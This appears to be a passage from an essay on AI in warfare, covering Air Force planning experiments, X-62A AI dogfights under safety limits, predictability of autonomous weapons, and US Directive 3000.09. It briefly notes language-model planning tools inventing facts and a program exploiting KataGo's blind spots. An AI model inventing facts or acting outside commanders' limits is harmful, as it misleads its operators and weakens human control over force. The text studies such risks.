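AlphaStar's designers assigned a value to each outcome: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A general who could take a town by losing half a brigade or shelling a hospital has no such formula and must judge whether the town is worth it. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armed forces that rely more on AI to need people more.

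The best reply is that much staff work consists of narrower problems. Once a commander has decided to strike a target, someone must work out which aircraft can reach it, with which weapon and how much fuel. By then the goal is clear and much of the data is in a spreadsheet. A side that solves such problems in seconds could gain a large advantage even if its machines never exercise broader judgment.

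### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force tested work of this kind in 2025 in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The second experiment, that summer, was about matching weapons to targets. A general said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the software's plans would have worked. He gave the example of choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather.

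Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, that the tools in the third experiment produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met that standard.

The comparison put the human planners at a disadvantage. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) explains that the organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems, about 20 pages of new documents and severe time pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The 97% figure is for the best of several tools, and the company behind it had reformatted every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use. None of the tools was ready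 for operational use. Producing options is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning.

This is good evidence for Scharre's point about speed. It also fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument, since people supplied the commander's goals and cleaned the data, and the software did the remaining work very well. It is less certain that this division of labour would survive a real campaign. In one DASH experiment, according to DefenseScoop, two companies' tools each generated and ranked more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No officer can read 300 plans under pressure, so the software's ranking partly determines which ones are considered. The think tank CSIS has published a warning that the line between machine prediction and human judgment will become increasingly blurred.

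The published results do not show whether the software's tactics differed from people's. The Air Force graded plans for validity but did not play them out against an enemy who could respond. A plan as unusual as AlphaGo's move 37 might have been graded invalid.

### Why language models are a different case

Some planning tools use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which are trained differently from self-play agents. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing. In this it resembles the part of AlphaGo that rated move 37 as very unlikely, not the search that chose the move. Developers then train the model further, often with reinforcement learning, but it starts from what people would write. Unless they also give it a simulator and a score, it cannot learn by trial and error that a strange plan wins battles.

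Language models also have different weaknesses from the game-playing agents. An update that added a new item to Dota 2 could require OpenAI's engineers to rework the network, whereas a language model can read a description of an unfamiliar weapon and include it in a plan at once. But it may invent a fact about the weapon or misread military acronyms that were rare in its training. The Air Force team observed no invented facts in the third DASH experiment, where the tools worked from a fixed set of data.

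Wargames are a natural place to compare language models with officers, but many, especially those about political crises, have no agreed score. Such games can show, for example, that a model escalates sooner than a group of experts, but not who was right. Scharre's examples of inhuman play come from games with a definite winner, which the agents could play millions of times. These examples are weak evidence about how a language model without that practice would plan a war.

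## Whether people can predict and control such systems

### Predicting a system and understanding it

Scharre expects commanders to trust a machine's quick reflexes more readily than a plan they cannot follow. An officer can check reflexes on a firing range, but a long-term plan is harder to check. If an agent sacrificed a company of tanks, as AlphaZero sacrifices chess pieces, a commander watching could not quickly tell whether the plan was brilliant or the agent had malfunctioned.

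Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines the qualities on which this trust depends. Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a system will do, and understandability is how well they can explain why it does it. Both terms were already central to the debate on autonomous weapons, but their meanings were still unclear, according to *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's press release for the report. UNIDIR (2021) summed up the ideal as a system that does what people expect, for reasons they can understand.

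People can sometimes explain a system's choices without being able to predict them, or the reverse. For example, a drone might circle over an area and attack any radar that switches on. Its rule is simple, and an engineer can explain every attack afterwards, but nobody can predict which radar it will hit because the enemy decides which ones to switch on. Another drone might use a neural network to recognise radar vehicles in camera images, and pick the right vehicle in 999 of 1,000 trials on a test range. Its operators could confidently predict its next choice on that range, but they might not know which features of the image it relies on.

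Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, stress that neither quality is fixed or universally measurable, since both depend on the user and the surroundings. The camera drone may be predictable on the range but not in a city full of delivery vans. The engineer who built it will understand it better than a soldier who first saw it last week. Calling a weapon predictable therefore means little without specifying for whom and under what conditions.

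Commanders can therefore also make a system more predictable without changing its software. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, recommends limits on an autonomous system's task, surroundings, area and time of operation. If the radar-hunting drone is allowed to search only a small patch of open sea for twenty minutes, it has few targets to choose from.

Understandability is harder to add afterwards. Some researchers propose "explainable AI", which gives reasons for its outputs, but *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) warns that such systems can be just as opaque in practice as those that give no reasons. The paper argues for building trust through training and use, with people acting as handlers. A search dog's handler can't explain how the dog picks out a scent, but learns over months of working with it when to rely on it. This trust depends on predictability, so it becomes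 less reliable the more the dog's working conditions differ from those in training.

### Working with human partners

Agents trained by self-play can fail when they have to work with unfamiliar partners. A partner's odd habits can hurt both teammates, whereas an opponent's odd habits in a two-sided contest such as go usually hurt the opponent. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. An agent that had practised only with copies of itself might learn to keep right and never crash in training, but then crash in Britain, where other drivers keep left.

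Heron gave a similar warning that Falco, which had learned to fight only among other agents, might act as though a human wingman would fly like another Falco. If the wingman broke off a head-on attack at 1,000 feet, as pilots learn to do, Falco could continue the attack as if it still had support.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues at Meta trained an agent, without human games, to play a version of Diplomacy that allows no talking. The agent learned a style of play incompatible with that of agents trained on human games. This result fits Scharre's point that agents need human data to cooperate with people.

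Meta's later agent, Cicero, could also negotiate in writing. The company described it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022). In 40 online games against people, Cicero scored more than twice the average of the human players and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Its planning method favours actions that have high value and that people are also likely to choose. In simplified form, the probability that it picks an action is proportional to

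h × e^(Q / λ)

Here h is the probability that a person would choose the action, Q is the action's expected value, and λ sets how closely the agent keeps to human habits. Suppose a familiar action has an h of 0.5 and a Q of 0.5, while a strange but better one has an h of 0.001 and a Q of 0.6. With λ at 0.1, the agent picks the strange action about once in 200 choices. With λ at 0.01, it picks it 98% of the time.

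In AlphaGo, the influence of human habits faded as the program searched, but in Cicero's formula it remains no matter how long the agent plans. Designers of a combat agent would also have to choose how much of this influence to keep. A high λ, which holds the agent closer to human behavior, would make it easier for human pilots to fly beside but would suppress many of the tactics that Scharre values.

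### Learning from the machine

The gap may also close if people learn to understand the machines' tactics. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. The quality of human play rose markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and those moves were more often good. Because a program rated the moves, some of the improvement may reflect players memorising openings that programs rate highly.

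Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested learning more directly in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. They extracted ideas from AlphaZero's network that were rare in human chess and chose positions to illustrate them. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve some of these, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then attempted new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions. With only four players and no comparison group, the experiment can't separate the effect of the ideas from that of practice.

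Both studies suggest that people can come to understand a strange tactic. But go players could use a strong program to check, reliably and as often as they wanted, which moves were good. Officers have no equally reliable way to check tactics for war. They could study an agent's tactics in a simulator, but the lessons may not hold in a real war if the simulator is inaccurate.

### Obeying the rules in a real aircraft

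In September 2023, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme moved from simulated to real dogfights. AI agents flew the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for testing, against ordinary F-16s with human pilots. The Air Force's account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Safety pilots in the X-62A could switch the AI off, but never had to during the dogfights.

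The agents learned in billions of simulated fights and consistently beat human pilots in simulation. But those simulations had no rule against breaking the aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the team did not add limits to protect the airframe until it prepared for the live flights. The simulated victories are therefore weak evidence of how well the agents fought under those limits.

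The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks within 2,000 feet. Kohler gives the aircraft's speed as 1,200 miles per hour, which is probably the combined speed of two jets flying at about 600 each. At that closing speed, aircraft 2,000 feet apart would collide in 1.1 seconds if neither turned. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the speed as Mach 2, and says the 21 flights came before the dogfights, rather than being the total.

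According to a DARPA video cited in Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, the X-62A never violated the human norms for safe flight. This is good evidence that engineers can add limits to a machine-learning pilot and that it can stay within them in a fast, close fight.

Such limits also change which tactics are worth using. Under the damage formula from the AlphaDogfight simulator, an aircraft that broke off every head-on pass 2,000 feet from its opponent could still attack head-on, but it would do only 16% of the damage it could do by keeping its aim until they were 500 feet apart.

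The safety record is encouraging but short. If an agent needed rescuing on one flight in ten, there would still be an 11% chance of 21 flights without a rescue. The engineers also changed the software throughout, sometimes within a day, so the 21 flights did not all test the same system. James Valpiani, who then commanded the Air Force's test pilot school, said there was no route to certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

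Officials withheld the score on national security grounds. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, said that asking who won did not capture the nuance of the testing. The score would have been weak evidence about combat anyway, because both sides followed safety rules and neither was trying to kill the other. A real enemy could also learn the agent's limits. For example, if an aircraft always turns away at a certain distance, an opponent who knows that distance can prepare for the turn.

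Limits of this kind work best for things an aircraft can measure, such as height, distance and the load on its wings. An engineer can check these limits without understanding the neural network that flies the plane. No similar instrument can measure whether an attack is worth losing the aircraft.

### Real sensors and longer ranges

The Air Force has begun to test AI agents with imperfect information, which was absent from AlphaDogfight. In April 2026, an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards its target, a T-38 jet trainer. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights and notes that earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs.

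An infrared sensor finds an aircraft by its heat and gives a good direction, but it does not measure distance directly. Intercepting a target with this sensor was therefore much harder than doing so with the exact position from a simulator. It was still easier than a dogfight, because an intercept only requires the agent to reach its target. The flights showed that an agent can act on real sensor data, but they did not test whether it could hold a 1-degree aim on an opponent trying to escape.

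Alongside these flights, the test school tried stricter safety rules to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, adds that the school tried these rules with an outside company's agent. If such rules work with any supplier's agent, the Air Force could change the pilot software without redesigning all its safeguards.

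AI pilots are also moving beyond a single experimental aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying an F-16 from VENOM, a programme that converts ordinary F-16s for AI testing without altering their core software. A pilot in the cockpit can switch between human and AI control. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reported that AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights by the autumn, and that the next step was combat beyond visual range, in which pilots rely on sensors and long-range missiles.

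In May and June 2025, an AI agent called Centaur, from the German company Helsing, flew a Swedish Saab Gripen E fighter in three tests. The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reports that by the third flight it was facing a Gripen D with a human crew. According to Breaking Defense, Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire, so firing still depended on the pilot.

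Reflexes matter less at longer range, because two aircraft 40 miles apart that close at 1,200 miles per hour have two minutes before they meet. Success depends more on judging when to fire, when to turn away, what the enemy knows and whether a radar contact is a decoy. Any inhuman advantage would therefore have to come largely from better planning, an advantage that Scharre expects commanders to distrust.

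Supervision also becomes harder. A safety pilot can recognise an imminent collision and take over, but it is harder to tell when to overrule an agent that splits a formation and sends two aircraft in a direction that seems pointless. DARPA's *AIR*, the page for the programme that will use the VENOM aircraft, lists problems that earlier research avoided, including larger battles, changing conditions, deception, and uncertainty about both the enemy and one's own side. Valpiani, by then a general managing the programme, said in July 2026 that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform and whether people could trust it.

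### Surprise and speed

A military wants its tactics to surprise the enemy but not its own commanders. This is possible up to a point, because the military can rehearse with its AI agent and the enemy usually can't. For example, the poker AI Libratus varied its bets at random, so its developers could know how often it would make a huge bet in a given position, but not whether it would do so in the next hand. A commander might accept similar uncertainty about the timing of patrols. It would be less acceptable for decisions such as whether to cross a border, where a single unexpected choice could widen a war.

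Rehearsal is also limited because neither side can practise against the other's actual agents, so nobody can observe in advance how the two will interact. Better testing cannot easily fix this. Spazian and colleagues warn of feedback loops between autonomous systems. Suppose each side's drones answer an attack with 20% more force than they received. Any officer could understand this rule, and it looks moderate by itself. But if each exchange takes two seconds, the force grows 38-fold after 20 exchanges, or 40 seconds.

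One remedy is to require a person's approval before each response, but that takes time. In his later interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre raised the problem of a rival whose machines make bad decisions but make them faster. A simple duel shows why this is a real difficulty. A machine fires first and hits with probability p. If it misses, a person fires back and hits 90% of the time. The machine is more likely to win whenever

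p > 0.9 × (1 − p)

which is true for any p above about 47%. A machine that misses half its shots therefore has a slight advantage over a person who rarely misses but always shoots second. Each side may prefer to keep people in charge and still remove them because it expects the other to do so.

Faster fighting does not necessarily make a war shorter or less bloody. Scharre thinks that, for political reasons, people will probably still have to suffer and die before a war ends.

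The main counterargument is that commanders don't want unreliable weapons. In the duel, a miss counts as harmless, but a real weapon that picks the wrong target may hit its own side, kill civilians or start a fight that nobody ordered. Mark Kelly, a retired general who led the Air Force's combat command, insisted that fighter pilots must be satisfied that drones are safe to fly with before the Air Force buys thousands of them, or the pilots would resist the technology. Spazian and colleagues concluded in 2021 that weapons that perform every step of a mission autonomously were probably not militarily desirable, feasible or legal.

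This self-interest discourages careless use, and the caution of the X-62A tests is consistent with it. It works less well when the faults are hidden. Commanders can reject a weapon that fails in trials, but a brittle agent may pass every trial and fail only against an enemy who behaves in a new way. A side that is losing may also accept a risk it would have refused in peacetime. The pressure for speed is strongest in tasks such as shooting down incoming missiles, where waiting for a person to decide can mean losing the ship. It is much weaker in planning a campaign, where taking a few minutes to think does little harm.

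### What US policy requires

The Pentagon's main rules on these questions are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Scharre helped write the original policy, issued in 2012, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023.

Under the 2023 version of the directive, designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring a person to approve every shot. A commander might satisfy it by choosing the area, time and type of target, then letting the weapon select individual targets within those limits. The directive does not define "appropriate" by a number of seconds or decisions, because the right level varies with the weapon and the situation.

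The testing requirements are directly relevant to inhuman tactics. Developers must show that a weapon works as intended in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and use feasible countermeasures. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. If machine learning changes how the system operates, the system must go through testing again. Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some categories are exempt, such as certain defensive systems under human supervision.

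These rules require systems to be predictable more than understandable. An agent whose reasoning nobody can explain could pass if it performed reliably and stayed within its limits. The hardest requirement to meet is that the system work against an adaptive adversary, since testers would need opponents as inventive as a wartime enemy, or as the program that found KataGo's blind spots.

The directive also lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, when the pressure to match a faster enemy is likely to be greatest.
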